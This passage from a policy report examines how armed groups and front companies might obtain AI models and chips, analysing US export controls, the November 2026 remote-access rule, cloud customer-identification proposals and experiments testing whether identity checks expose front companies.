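Criminals under armed protection have gone further. AP found that software sold to scammers used American models, chiefly ChatGPT and Gemini, to work in dozens of languages and to supervise the workers. A man trafficked to a compound in Myanmar said he chatted with more than 100 people at once on a typical shift, and his records showed about 50,000 targets in a month. The software's makers had built the models in, so the workers apparently needed no accounts with the AI developers, and a developer would see a software company as its customer. OpenAI banned three accounts after AP shared its findings.

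The US Department of Justice says in an affidavit that DKBA members reportedly help secure one set of compounds. Nobody has shown that the DKBA itself uses the models.

Some of the most serious warnings are about uses of AI that no one has shown to have happened. Rudaw reported in August 2025 that analysts feared chatbots trained on extremist messages, and that Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism had warned of AI agents running tens of thousands of bots at once. The terrorism researcher Colin Clarke told Rudaw that there was "not too much cause for concern at the moment", but that Islamic State adapts quickly.

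### AI modules in drones

Small computers that can run AI on a drone are ordinary commercial products. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U contained a Chinese-made computer built around Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a module sold for robots and cameras. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in 2022, so the part probably came through resellers.

Such modules fall below the export-control thresholds for data-centre chips. Nvidia advertises 67 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the cheapest Jetson Orin kit, which it priced at $249 in late 2024. That gives a total processing performance (TPP) of at most 536, about a ninth of the main control's threshold of 4,800. Other rules still restrict sales to Russia or to a sanctioned group, but a seller has little reason to examine a $249 order.

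Both armies in the war in Ukraine fly drones with AI modules. As far as public reports show, armed groups' drones are simpler. The UN team lists frames, motors, flight controllers and optics among the parts that Al-Shabaab tried to buy, but no AI computer. Islamic State's West African branch bought drone parts through open commercial channels and assembled the drones itself, so the same channels could probably supply an AI module.

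### What a group would need a front company for

An armed group can download an open-weight model without a front company. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up about 4 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop. A model with a trillion parameters, the size of Moonshot's Kimi K2 from 2025, needs about 500 gigabytes at the same precision, which fits in the 640 gigabytes of GPU memory in a standard server with eight H100s.

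DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, for about two months to train its V3 model. The table uses the price in the Earthmade case, about $281,000 for an eight-chip server.

| Aim | AI chips needed | Cost | What a front would have to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate and write with a small model | None | A laptop | Nothing |
| Run a very large open-weight model | 8 | About $281,000 | The buyer, if the seller asks |
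| Run many copies of it at once | 100 or more | $3.5 million or more | The buyer, or the tenant if the chips are rented |
| Train a model like DeepSeek V3 | About 2,000 | About $72 million | The buyer, and the purpose of a whole data centre |

The richest armed groups may be able to afford AI chips. The UN team reports that JNIM received a single ransom of around $50 million in 2025, which would buy about 1,400 chips at the Earthmade price. JNIM would still need somewhere to run them for months without a power cut or an air strike. Renting would suit it better, but would require a company with a believable reason to train models. Nobody has reported that JNIM has tried this.

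For anything smaller, the Starlink cases suggest that a group would buy through an individual rather than a company. Registers of beneficial owners do not help a seller whose customer is an individual lending their name. The headquarters test would not help in the Sahel either, because Mali, Niger and Nigeria are not in Country Group D:5.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

Controls on closed models can only withhold abilities that a group cannot get from downloadable models. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculated that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on benchmark scores. For cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a gap of six to seven months.

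Access controls do almost nothing to keep armed groups from using AI for propaganda and translation, because models good enough for both have been free to download for years. The delay before open models catch up with closed ones could matter most in cybersecurity. The UN team says al-Qaida and Islamic State are both trying to recruit computer experts, and that a hacker group pledged allegiance to al-Qaida's de facto leader in August 2025. Six months gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses with the closed model before attackers can use an open one, provided they use that time.

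The lag is an average over tests, and its practical effect on an armed group may differ. A group without skilled staff may get little from either model, while one with a few good programmers might find that a three-month-old model meets all its needs.

If distillation from American models has helped Chinese developers keep up, access controls that stop it would also slow the improvement of the open-weight models that armed groups can download, even though the controls were aimed at Chinese companies.

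### Whether compute controls should aim at armed groups

One argument against aiming chip controls at armed groups is that their documented AI work needs no restricted chip. An eight-chip H100 server has a TPP of about 127,000, roughly 1% of the level at which the November 2026 remote-access rule applies. A rule strict enough to catch that server would also cover universities, hospitals and small firms everywhere, and BIS has only about a dozen officers abroad to check on buyers. The same effort would probably achieve more if directed at drone parts, satellite terminals or ransom money, which armed groups are known to want.

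The opposing argument is that if capable models keep needing less computing power to run, a group will be able to do with one server what now takes a data centre, and by then the chips will already be in circulation. Suppliers also tend to act late. Russian units came to depend on Starlink in the two years between Ukraine's first accusation about the service and the list of approved terminals. Checks that companies build now to catch Chinese front companies would already be in place if an armed group later sought access.

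But falling costs hurt chip controls as well as help them. If eight chips are enough to do serious harm, export rules cannot keep track of them, just as governments failed to keep track of satellite terminals that fit in a pickup truck. The disagreement is therefore about whether the danger comes from one good answer or from thousands of copies of a model working at once. A group needs at most one server to get one good answer, but the bot armies that Hadley fears would need many chips for a long time, and the easiest way to get those would be to rent them from a cloud company.

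Current evidence favors the first view for hardware. The second is partly right for rented chips and closed models, because the seller stays in contact with the user. Even there, an armed group's order would look like thousands of other small orders. If a cloud company cut off every customer who resembled the group, it would repeat the outcome of SpaceX's cutoff in Myanmar, where the hospital lost its connection while the scammers got online by cable.

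## What must chip sellers and cloud companies know about their customers?

US export rules have long required companies that ship controlled chips to consider who will use them. Companies that kept the chips and rented them out had almost no such duty until November 2026, although they deal with their customers for the whole lease. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote nearly all of these rules with Chinese companies in mind, and the rules are poorly suited to armed groups.

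### Red flags in a sale

An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that a chip is going to a prohibited user or use. Under BIS's regulations, knowledge includes awareness that this is highly probable, and a seller who deliberately avoids the facts counts as knowing them. BIS also publishes a list of red flags, such as an order that doesn't suit the buyer's line of business. Its example is a small bakery that orders sophisticated computers, and a Tampa property company that orders GPUs is a similar case. BIS adds to the list from time to time, as in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

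In May 2025 BIS issued guidance specific to AI chips. Its warning signs included a customer that had not bought such chips before October 2022, when the controls began, and a data centre that could not show it had the power and cooling to run them. According to National Law Review, BIS also directed exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. About 14,000 H100s draw that much before cooling, so an order for a few hundred servers would have been far below that threshold.

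Checking for red flags relies heavily on the seller's judgment. A supplier that notices nothing suspicious can ship, and a well-prepared front company shows few warning signs. In 2025 the duty also fell mainly on whoever shipped the hardware, and the guidance did not require cloud companies to identify their own tenants.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way for sales of H200-class chips to China, but required the Chinese purchaser to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. For ten months, a licensed data centre in Shanghai therefore had a clearer duty to check its tenants than one in Kuala Lumpur did.

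### Identifying foreign cloud customers

The US government first tried to make cloud companies identify their customers because of hacking. Foreign hackers had been renting American servers under false names, using them for an attack and abandoning them before investigators arrived. On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign account holders.

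The department published its proposal three years later, in January 2024. Providers and the foreign resellers of their services would have to collect and verify each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and internet addresses. They would have to certify every year that they had a working programme for doing so. Providers would also have to report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, a requirement that drew on a 2023 order by President Biden.

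Commerce took comments until 29 April 2024 and had not finished the rule when the administration changed. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the reports on AI training, but left his own 2021 order in place. The identification rule has apparently still not taken effect. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes Chinese firms renting chips in Virginia as a gap in the controls of November 2026, and mentions no identification requirement that would help close it.

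Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had proposed a scheme better suited to AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They took the idea from banking, where a bank must establish who a customer is before opening an account. Companies that rent out computing power would verify the identity of customers who rent more than a set amount, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim argued that renting gives a regulator finer control than selling, because a provider can ration or suspend rented computing power at any time, while a seller loses control of a chip once it is sold.

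The proposal would move the threshold for customer checks as AI developed, so that it caught the largest training runs and left other customers alone. That design suits concerns about powerful new models, but it would do little about an armed group, whose order would fall far below any such threshold. The proposal also notes that other countries would need to adopt the scheme, since customers who disliked the checks could rent elsewhere.

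### Companies that listed firms own

A seller can check a customer's name against the Entity List, but a listed firm can buy through a subsidiary with another name. BIS published the affiliates rule on 30 September 2025 to deal with this. It extends the restrictions on listed firms to any company in which they hold at least 50 per cent, counting indirect and combined stakes. If one listed firm owns 30 per cent of a company and another owns 25 per cent, the company faces the same restrictions as its owners.

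Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) likens the rule to the test that the US Treasury applies to companies owned by people under sanctions. The rule gives sellers much more work, because checking a name takes seconds, while working out who owns half of a company can mean following a chain of registers through several countries. A seller who knows that a listed firm is a part owner but doesn't know the size of its stake must find out or apply for a licence.

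The rule was in force for about six weeks. After Washington and Beijing agreed a trade truce, BIS (2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, BIS has to list each subsidiary by name, as it did with the companies linked to Megaspeed, and a new subsidiary is free to buy until BIS notices and lists it.

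The headquarters test for AI chips already covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so the affiliates rule would add most where the listed firm is based elsewhere, such as in Singapore. An owner could still evade both by hiding behind a nominee.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) announced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual description for an agency to give its own regulation. WilmerHale reads the phrase as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. The rule uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order changed the official term.

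The central provision applies to anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip, or a server containing one, knowing that it is destined for a data centre that gives companies based in Macau or a D:5 country access to more than 12 million TPP. The data centre can be anywhere outside the United States. BIS will consider licence applications case by case, and none of its usual exceptions is available.

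In a hypothetical sale, Elm Cloud, a Norwegian neocloud, orders 100 servers with 800 H100s from an American manufacturer. Neither Norway nor the home of Elm's parent is a D:5 country, so the manufacturer could have shipped under the older rules. Now it must also obtain Elm's customer checks, which have to show whether persons based in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control any of Elm's tenants. According to National Law Review, BIS wants the checks to cover control as well as ownership so that Chinese companies cannot escape through restructurings or spin-offs.

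If Elm cannot or will not answer, for whatever reason, the law presumes that the manufacturer knows of a prohibited use, and the manufacturer must resolve the doubt or stop the sale. An operator that cited confidentiality, as Datasection did about its main customer, would now have trouble buying chips.

If Elm's records show no such tenants, the manufacturer can ship without a licence. It still has to keep the records, according to National Law Review (2026), and tell Elm that a later change of use may need BIS's permission. Suppose Elm leases all 800 chips a year later to the Oslo subsidiary of a Shenzhen company. Although the servers haven't moved, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer inside Norway, so Elm needs a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this applies whether or not the company holding the chips took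 part in the original sale.

A supplier still relies on what Elm tells it, and Elm relies on what its tenants say. If a tenant lies well enough to pass a careful check, nobody else in the chain has knowledge, and only the tenant has done wrong.

### How the rule counts computing power

BIS adds together the computing power that all the restricted companies in a data centre can use. Ten Shanghai start-ups with 100 H100s each would together exceed the limit, although none comes near it alone. BIS also combines "linked data centers", which are separate sites, connected at least digitally, that share resources and balance work as a single system. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS would treat the sites as one, and whether to keep the capacity that serves Chinese customers separate from the rest.

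The rule also covers indirect access. Holland & Knight quote BIS's explanation that a licence is needed for a data centre to serve a customer outside the D:5 countries if that customer is training AI models for a D:5 company, taking part in such training, or "providing SI models to a D:5 company". The last condition might cover a French developer that rents 1,000 H100s in Sweden and sells its finished model to a Beijing bank, even though the same rule abolished the control on exporting closed models' parameters. It is unclear whether selling answers from a model, without handing over the model, would count.

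A careful seller can get even the list of restricted countries wrong. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Cambodia as restricted, although BIS removed it from Group D:5 in February.

BIS now reads its 2023 control as covering data centres of any size where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power. A Chinese tenant using 240 H100s in a 400-chip data centre has about 3.8 million TPP, less than a third of the new threshold, but it uses 60% of the chips, so on BIS's reading the supplier needed a licence for them. A small neocloud with one large Chinese customer may therefore face more legal risk than a big one with several.

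### Existing rentals and the exemption for recommender systems

Data centres that already supply a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027. BIS did not define a significant volume, but A&O Shearman thinks it is reasonable to assume it means more than 12 million TPP. An operator that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions", which seems to mean losing its supply of new chips. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not say which prohibition the operator would be breaking in the meantime.

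Computing for commercial recommender systems is exempt. These programs rank, filter or suggest products or content, such as the next video on a social media app. BIS says they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption applies only if the data centre uses the chips for nothing else, the program does not generate text, images, audio, video or software, and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS.

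The exemption could matter a great deal because of who rents the chips. DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres with probable Chinese tenants in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk takes this to be ByteDance, which has a huge recommender system and a large generative AI business. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk that the exemption, if BIS applies it broadly, could become "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". The same H100 can switch between ranking videos and training a chatbot, so BIS will have to find out what is running on the chips, and the supplier's report will not be enough to establish that.

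### Licences for the five diversion-risk countries

The separate licence for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil has no threshold and applies whoever the tenants are, so even one server for a Brazilian university needs it. For American-owned buyers, monthly reports replace the licence. These must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP and the quantity. Together, the reports and licence applications should soon give BIS much of the importer list that Malaysia's trade minister asked Washington for.

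An American-owned data centre in Malaysia can import freely under this provision but still needs a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. WilmerHale notes that the remote-access control has no exception for American operators.

BIS has published no criteria for remote-access licences, so it is hard to predict how readily it will grant them. One precedent is discouraging for Chinese applicants. According to ChinaTalk, a congressional disclosure of 19 November showed that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned every application without approving or refusing it.

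### What 12 million TPP can do

The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers, to exceed the threshold. Fewer of the newer chips are needed, 334 B200s or 223 B300s by National Law Review's count. Nvidia also sells B200s in racks of 72, and it takes five racks to exceed the threshold.

The threshold converts easily into a speed. Divided by a bit length of 16, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, and 40 per cent of the rated speed is a reasonable assumption. The total is then:

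7.5 × 10^17 × 7.8 × 10^6 × 0.4 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek's V3 is a good yardstick because the company published the details. It trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion of the model's parameters active for each one. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, which gives 3.3 × 10^24. (That is about a third of what DeepSeek's chips could have done at full speed in the time, so 40 per cent is slightly generous.)

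| Training run or limit | Operations | Multiple of 90 days at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million TPP for 90 days | 2.3 × 10^24 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3, 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.4 |
| Reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order | 10^26 | 43 |
| Grok 4, 2025, as estimated by Epoch AI | 5 × 10^26 | 215 |

A tenant just under the threshold could repeat the final V3 training run in about four months, not counting the experiments that led up to it. A run on the scale of Grok 4 would take that tenant more than 50 years, and the leading models of late 2026 probably needed more computing than Grok 4. Chinese companies competing at the frontier with rented chips would therefore far exceed the threshold, and a large service that only runs finished models would also exceed it.

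BIS set the capacity limit much lower than the Biden administration would have. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced, would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. A capacity limit is also easier to apply than a limit on total operations, such as the one in Biden's order. Both parties know how many chips a lease covers when they sign it, whereas counting operations means monitoring the tenant's work.

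### If a front rents 50 chips for an armed group

Suppose Fir Analytics, an invented company in Dubai, rents 50 H100s from Elm Cloud on behalf of an armed group. No known case resembles this. The chips would fill six eight-chip servers, each of which could run a copy of a very large open-weight model. Over 90 days, the 50 chips could perform about 1.5 × 10^23 operations, a twentieth of what it took to train DeepSeek-V3.

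| Duty | Does it bind Elm? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-access licence | No | 50 H100s come to 0.8 million TPP, about 7% of the threshold |
| Licence under the 2023 headquarters control | Probably not | The group has no registered parent and uses a small share of Elm's chips |
| Identification of foreign cloud customers | No | The US rule is only a proposal, and it covers American providers |
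| Sanctions | Yes, if the group is on a list that binds Elm | Sanctions have no minimum size |
| Laws against supporting terrorism | Only if Elm knows enough about whom it is serving | The main American offence requires knowledge |

The screening Elm does for its chip supplier might happen to reveal a group that controls Fir. It covers control by persons located in a D:5 country, so if Fir answered truthfully, it would have to disclose a group in Sudan or Somalia, but not one in Mali, which is outside D:5. The rental would not need a licence in either case.

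Sanctions are stricter. The UN Security Council requires every member state to freeze the assets of al-Qaida, Islamic State and the associated groups it has listed, and to stop its citizens and companies from making funds or economic resources available to them. The United States has a longer list. An American cloud company that serves a group on it can face a civil penalty even if it did not know who the customer was. A foreign company can fall under American law if, for instance, payments pass through a bank in New York. But none of these laws specifies which checks a cloud company must run. Most companies compare customers' names with the lists, which would not include Fir.

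Under American criminal law, anyone who knowingly gives "material support" to a designated foreign terrorist organisation can go to prison for up to 20 years. Members of the Tamil Tigers' buying network pleaded guilty to this offence. Support includes services, so it could cover rented computing power. Fir's director would be at serious risk. Elm would not, unless it had learned who was behind Fir or had deliberately avoided finding out.

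Civil suits are also unlikely to make Elm check its customers more closely. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for letting the group use their platforms. The platforms did little to screen new users, but the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had offered the group the same services as everyone else and had no particular connection with the attack.

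Sanctions would not apply to an unlisted group. Aum Shinrikyo was not on any American list before the Tokyo attack, and a similar group today could rent 50 chips in its own name.

### Whether BIS had the authority

BIS's old advice that supplying computing power was not an export dates from January 2009, and BIS repeated it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers, is written in terms of controlling items, but renting out computing power is a service.

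The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would let BIS control remote access. The House passed versions of it in 2024 and January 2026, but it had not become law when WilmerHale examined the question in November. If it has not become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

WilmerHale thinks the bill's history weakens BIS's position, because BIS pressed for the bill, apparently assuming that it needed new powers. The best reply is that the rule sets a condition on how people use American chips after export, as BIS has long done with other goods, for example by forbidding their use in weapons programmes. That argument works well for a manufacturer shipping servers to Elm Cloud, but less well for Elm two years later, when it is selling only computing time.

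The rule would be hard to challenge in court because the 2018 act exempts BIS from the statute under which companies normally sue over federal regulations. A challenger would probably have to show that BIS had acted entirely outside its powers.

BIS's claims about earlier rentals are more open to challenge, and Morrison Foerster calls them "contestable". BIS says that companies which broke the 2023 control, as it now interprets it, should come forward voluntarily. A company that reports its old leases would be admitting to a breach that no court has recognised, but staying silent risks a penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction, which is what Applied Materials paid in its settlement.

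### What the rule may cost and achieve

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That is about ten times the reported value of Datasection's contracts with its largest customer. Some of the business was already in doubt. Oracle, for example, dropped a planned five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November after US officials raised concerns, ChinaTalk reports.

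Companies with no Chinese tenants need no remote-access licence, but they object to having to trace their customers' owners and keep the evidence. They have to do so because a supplier will suspect a data centre that has no records. WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low", and Morrison Foerster has urged companies to send BIS comments on it before the deadline of 19 January 2027. BIS expects only about 100 more licence applications a year. That may be right, but applications are the smallest part of the burden, because sellers that don't need to apply still have to do the checks that show this.

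John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the Commerce rule "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). ChinaTalk also supports the rule and has tried to gauge its importance. It estimates that rented chips abroad make up about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and a third of what Chinese companies can use to train their most advanced models. That third equals about 1.2 million H100s, ten times the total from the reported deals with INF Tech, Tencent and ByteDance. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative, since they are based on tracked data-centre capacity, most of it in Johor, and on judgments about who the tenants are.

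In the article's model, every ten percentage points of this rented computing that the rule stops sets China's frontier computing back by a little more than a month by the end of 2028. The six months in the article's title therefore correspond to stopping roughly half of it. The model measures chips, and the effect on the quality of Chinese AI models could be smaller, since distillation and better methods can make up for some missing hardware.

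Chinese companies could also rent chips in the United States. The new licence applies to exports, so it does not cover chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to close this gap. The identification rule proposed in 2024 would at least have required American cloud companies to identify these customers.

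## Do identity checks catch front companies?

The American rules of November 2026 rely on chip suppliers to ask cloud companies who they are, and on cloud companies to ask the same of their tenants. Researchers can test whether such questions expose liars by inventing customers and counting how many are accepted. Academics and government investigators have tried this on company-formation agents, banks, sellers of military equipment and regulators of radioactive materials. None of the tests involved AI chips or cloud accounts. Some of the invented customers were meant to look like financiers of terrorism, and most placed small orders, so the results are better evidence about armed groups than about large Chinese companies.

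### Buying a company without showing a passport

Most people who want a shell company buy one from an agent, who files the papers, pays the registration fee and can often supply a nominee director. FATF's anti-money-laundering standards require countries to make sure the authorities can identify a company's beneficial owner. In practice, the agent usually has to collect proof of identity from the customer.

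In *Global Shell Games*, a 2012 report they expanded into a book in 2014, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether agents do this. Their team sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries, posing as consultants who wanted a company for tax, liability and confidentiality reasons. They asked what it would cost and which identity documents they would need.

The researchers varied the emails and assigned them to agents at random, so that any difference in the replies came from the wording. In the baseline version, the consultant lived in a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In a second, the consultant came from a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and worked in government procurement. In a third, the consultant was a citizen of a country associated with terrorism, such as Lebanon or Yemen, and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim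 charities.

Of the agents who replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of a government-issued photo ID, and about 22% asked for no identification at all. The table gives the results outside the main American sample. Its last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

| Customer | Emails | Agents who replied | Replies that required no ID | Replies that required certified ID |
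|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,118 | 55% | 16% | 34% |
| Hints of corruption | 429 | 46% | 19% | 33% |
| Hints of terrorism | 425 | 42% | 13% | 37% |

Agents were less likely to reply to a suspicious customer, but those who did asked for much the same documents as they asked of a Norwegian. Counting the agents who did not reply, a customer with apparent links to terrorism would have had to approach 18.5 agents on average to find one who required no identification, compared with 11.5 for the baseline customer. The extra approaches are a real but small obstacle, since a customer can make them by email.

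The researchers later sent a harmless note to the agents who had never replied, asking only whether they were still in business. More than 90% ignored that too, so caution does not explain most of the earlier silence.

Reminding agents of the international rule made little difference overall, although *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) found that agents in tax havens responded to mentions of international law. American agents became more careful when the email mentioned the tax authorities. When customers offered extra money for confidentiality, the share of agents who demanded certified documents fell from 18.9% to 14.2%.

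### Rich countries did worse than tax havens

A customer needed to approach about 8 agents in rich countries, 12 in developing countries and 25 in tax havens to find one who would skip identification. Only ten of the 1,722 firms in the American sample asked for certified identification. None of the agents approached in the Cayman Islands, the Bahamas or Jersey offered to set up a company without any identification.

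Findley and colleagues conclude that rich countries could enforce the rule but are unwilling to, since poorer countries manage it. Several of the countries that license and audit their agents had nearly perfect records, while the United States did not regulate its agents. Outside pressure had also led the tax havens to tighten their laws.

In the invented example of Birch Holdings, the Seychelles company's director secretly held its shares for a Chinese firm. A Seychelles agent would probably have asked him for a passport, and he had a genuine one. It would have confirmed his identity without revealing the Chinese firm. The experiment could not measure how often agents notice that a customer with genuine documents is acting for someone else.

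The researchers repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share of emails that led to an offer with no identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, while the share answered with a demand for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The second round used a different list of agents, so the apparent decline in compliance may not be real, but the figures show no clear improvement. In the first round, the strictness of each jurisdiction's laws accounted for about 17% of the variation in agents' behaviour, and the United States was the worst outlier among the major centres.

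### Banks

A front company usually needs a bank account, and banks face much stricter duties than company agents. To test the banks, the same three researchers incorporated a dozen companies and asked for accounts in their names at internationally connected banks around the world. Some of the companies suggested corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others were innocuous.

The rules require banks to check riskier customers more closely. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) found in *Banking bad?* that a customer's risk made little difference to whether banks replied, offered an account or identified the owners. The amount of money the customer promised to bring made equally little difference, which is odd if banks were weighing profit against risk. The researchers think the best explanation may be that banks follow fixed routines regardless of the customer.

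FATF's president, Marcus Pleyer, made the same complaint in 2021. He said most banks and supervisors "take a basic tick-box approach" and check that forms are complete without looking at the real risks.

The experiment covered only the initial email approach. A bank may learn more when it opens the account, and it sees the payments afterwards. Still, a chip seller should not be much reassured by a new customer having a bank account.

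### Undercover tests by the US government

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, has repeatedly invented companies to test controls on dangerous goods. In 2007, its investigators applied for two licences to buy machines containing radioactive material. Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007) told a Senate subcommittee in *Nuclear Security* that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent a licence to a company that existed only on paper, four weeks after it applied. The NRC had given its examiners 12 screening criteria, including an internet search for the applicant, but examiners could skip them if they saw nothing suspicious. A state examiner handling the other application said she would visit the company's office before granting a licence. There was no office, so the investigators withdrew the application.

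The NRC then told examiners to stop presuming good faith and to visit every unknown applicant. GAO tried again, this time with three companies that had leased empty premises and done nothing to furnish them. GAO's *Nuclear Security*, its 2016 report on the test, describes how two of the three failed:

- One set of officials asked detailed questions about the company's past business, requested a state business licence that it didn't have, and tried to verify the work history of its safety officer, which GAO had made up.
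- Another told the applicant to come back when the site looked like a working business, with the safety equipment installed.

The third official accepted the company's promises and handed over the licence at the end of the visit. That regulator had a longer and more detailed application form than the other two, and it had been rated satisfactory in every area of its latest performance review. One of the two regulators that refused had recently been under special supervision because of problems with its licensing staff. The length of the form and the results of the review did not predict whether an official would doubt the applicant's claims.

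For its 2009 test, GAO used a fake company with a website and rented mailboxes. It tried to buy sensitive goods inside the United States, as Janford Realtor and Hao Global later did with GPUs. The test covered 12 items, including night-vision equipment and a computer for a fighter aircraft's engine (Kutz, 2009, *Military And Dual-Use Technology*). GAO bought ten, borrowed one and confirmed that it could have bought the last.

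Several of these sellers did check. Some required a signed statement about the end use, which the investigators filled in falsely. One noticed the billing and delivery addresses differed and called the credit card company, which confirmed the card was valid. Another ran a public-records search on the fictitious buyer and saw nothing wrong. Since American law did not require them to investigate domestic customers, most went no further. A distributor that sold night-vision equipment only to the armed forces and police signed up the fake company as a reseller, which let the company get around that restriction.

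For *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), GAO again tested controls on radioactive materials, this time with forged licences. Two American vendors shipped the materials, which the investigators refused on delivery and returned. A foreign vendor asked the state regulator whether the licence was real. The regulator saw that it was forged and alerted the FBI. No American rule had required the vendor to ask, and it lost the sale by asking. In 2026 GAO reported that the NRC had still not added the security features GAO had recommended.

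| Test | Attempts | Succeeded | What stopped the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences, 2007 | 2 | 1 | An announced site visit |
| Sensitive goods, 2009 | 12 | 12 | |
| Licences, 2016 | 3 | 1 | Site visits, questions and calls to third parties |
| Purchases with forged licences, 2022 | 3 | 2 | A query to the regulator |
| **Total** | **20** | **16** | |

GAO's four unsuccessful attempts all failed because somebody visited or planned to visit the premises, or questioned someone outside the company. Twenty attempts are too few to give a reliable success rate. GAO also chose targets where it suspected weaknesses and deliberately left its premises empty. The kind of visit that would have exposed GAO's companies did not expose Super Micro's customer, which allegedly had a warehouse of replica servers.

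### What money-laundering checks achieve

Banking is the largest trial of customer identification, and the best-known estimate of its results is poor. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) estimates that the whole system has less than a 0.1% effect on criminal finances. *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the figures behind this estimate. Authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds each year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance.

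Nobody has a good measurement of the $3 trillion, since criminals don't report their income. Pol describes the data as "poorly validated" in an abstract quoted in Jolly Contrarian's *Anti-money laundering*. But the conclusion would hold even if the true sum intercepted were ten times higher, since that would still be 1% of the total.

A more serious objection is that seizures are a poor measure of what the checks do. The checks may deter some criminals from using banks, force others to pay for intermediaries, and leave records that help convict people for the underlying crime. The $3 billion does not include these effects. Bank records certainly matter in the chip cases, where prosecutors used transfers to connect Hao Global and Earthmade to money from abroad.

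The estimate is less informative than the experiments for a company that sells chips or computing time. The estimate measures how much dirty money the state recovers, but the seller wants to know whether a particular customer is lying.

### Company ownership registers

A government register of beneficial owners could spare sellers from tracing owners themselves. Britain has had a public one since 2016, but for years it accepted whatever companies entered. Findley and colleagues mention an owner listed as Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". In November 2025, Britain began requiring new directors and owners to prove their identity, with existing ones to follow. This should remove invented people from the register, but it will not remove real people who hold shares for somebody else.

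Access has become harder in the European Union, where the Court of Justice ruled in 2022 against opening the registers to the general public.

The United States has weakened its rules on reporting company ownership. Under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, most small companies had to report their owners to the Treasury from January 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, so the requirement now covers only foreign companies that register to do business there. Investigators could have consulted the database, but chip distributors could not, because it was never public.

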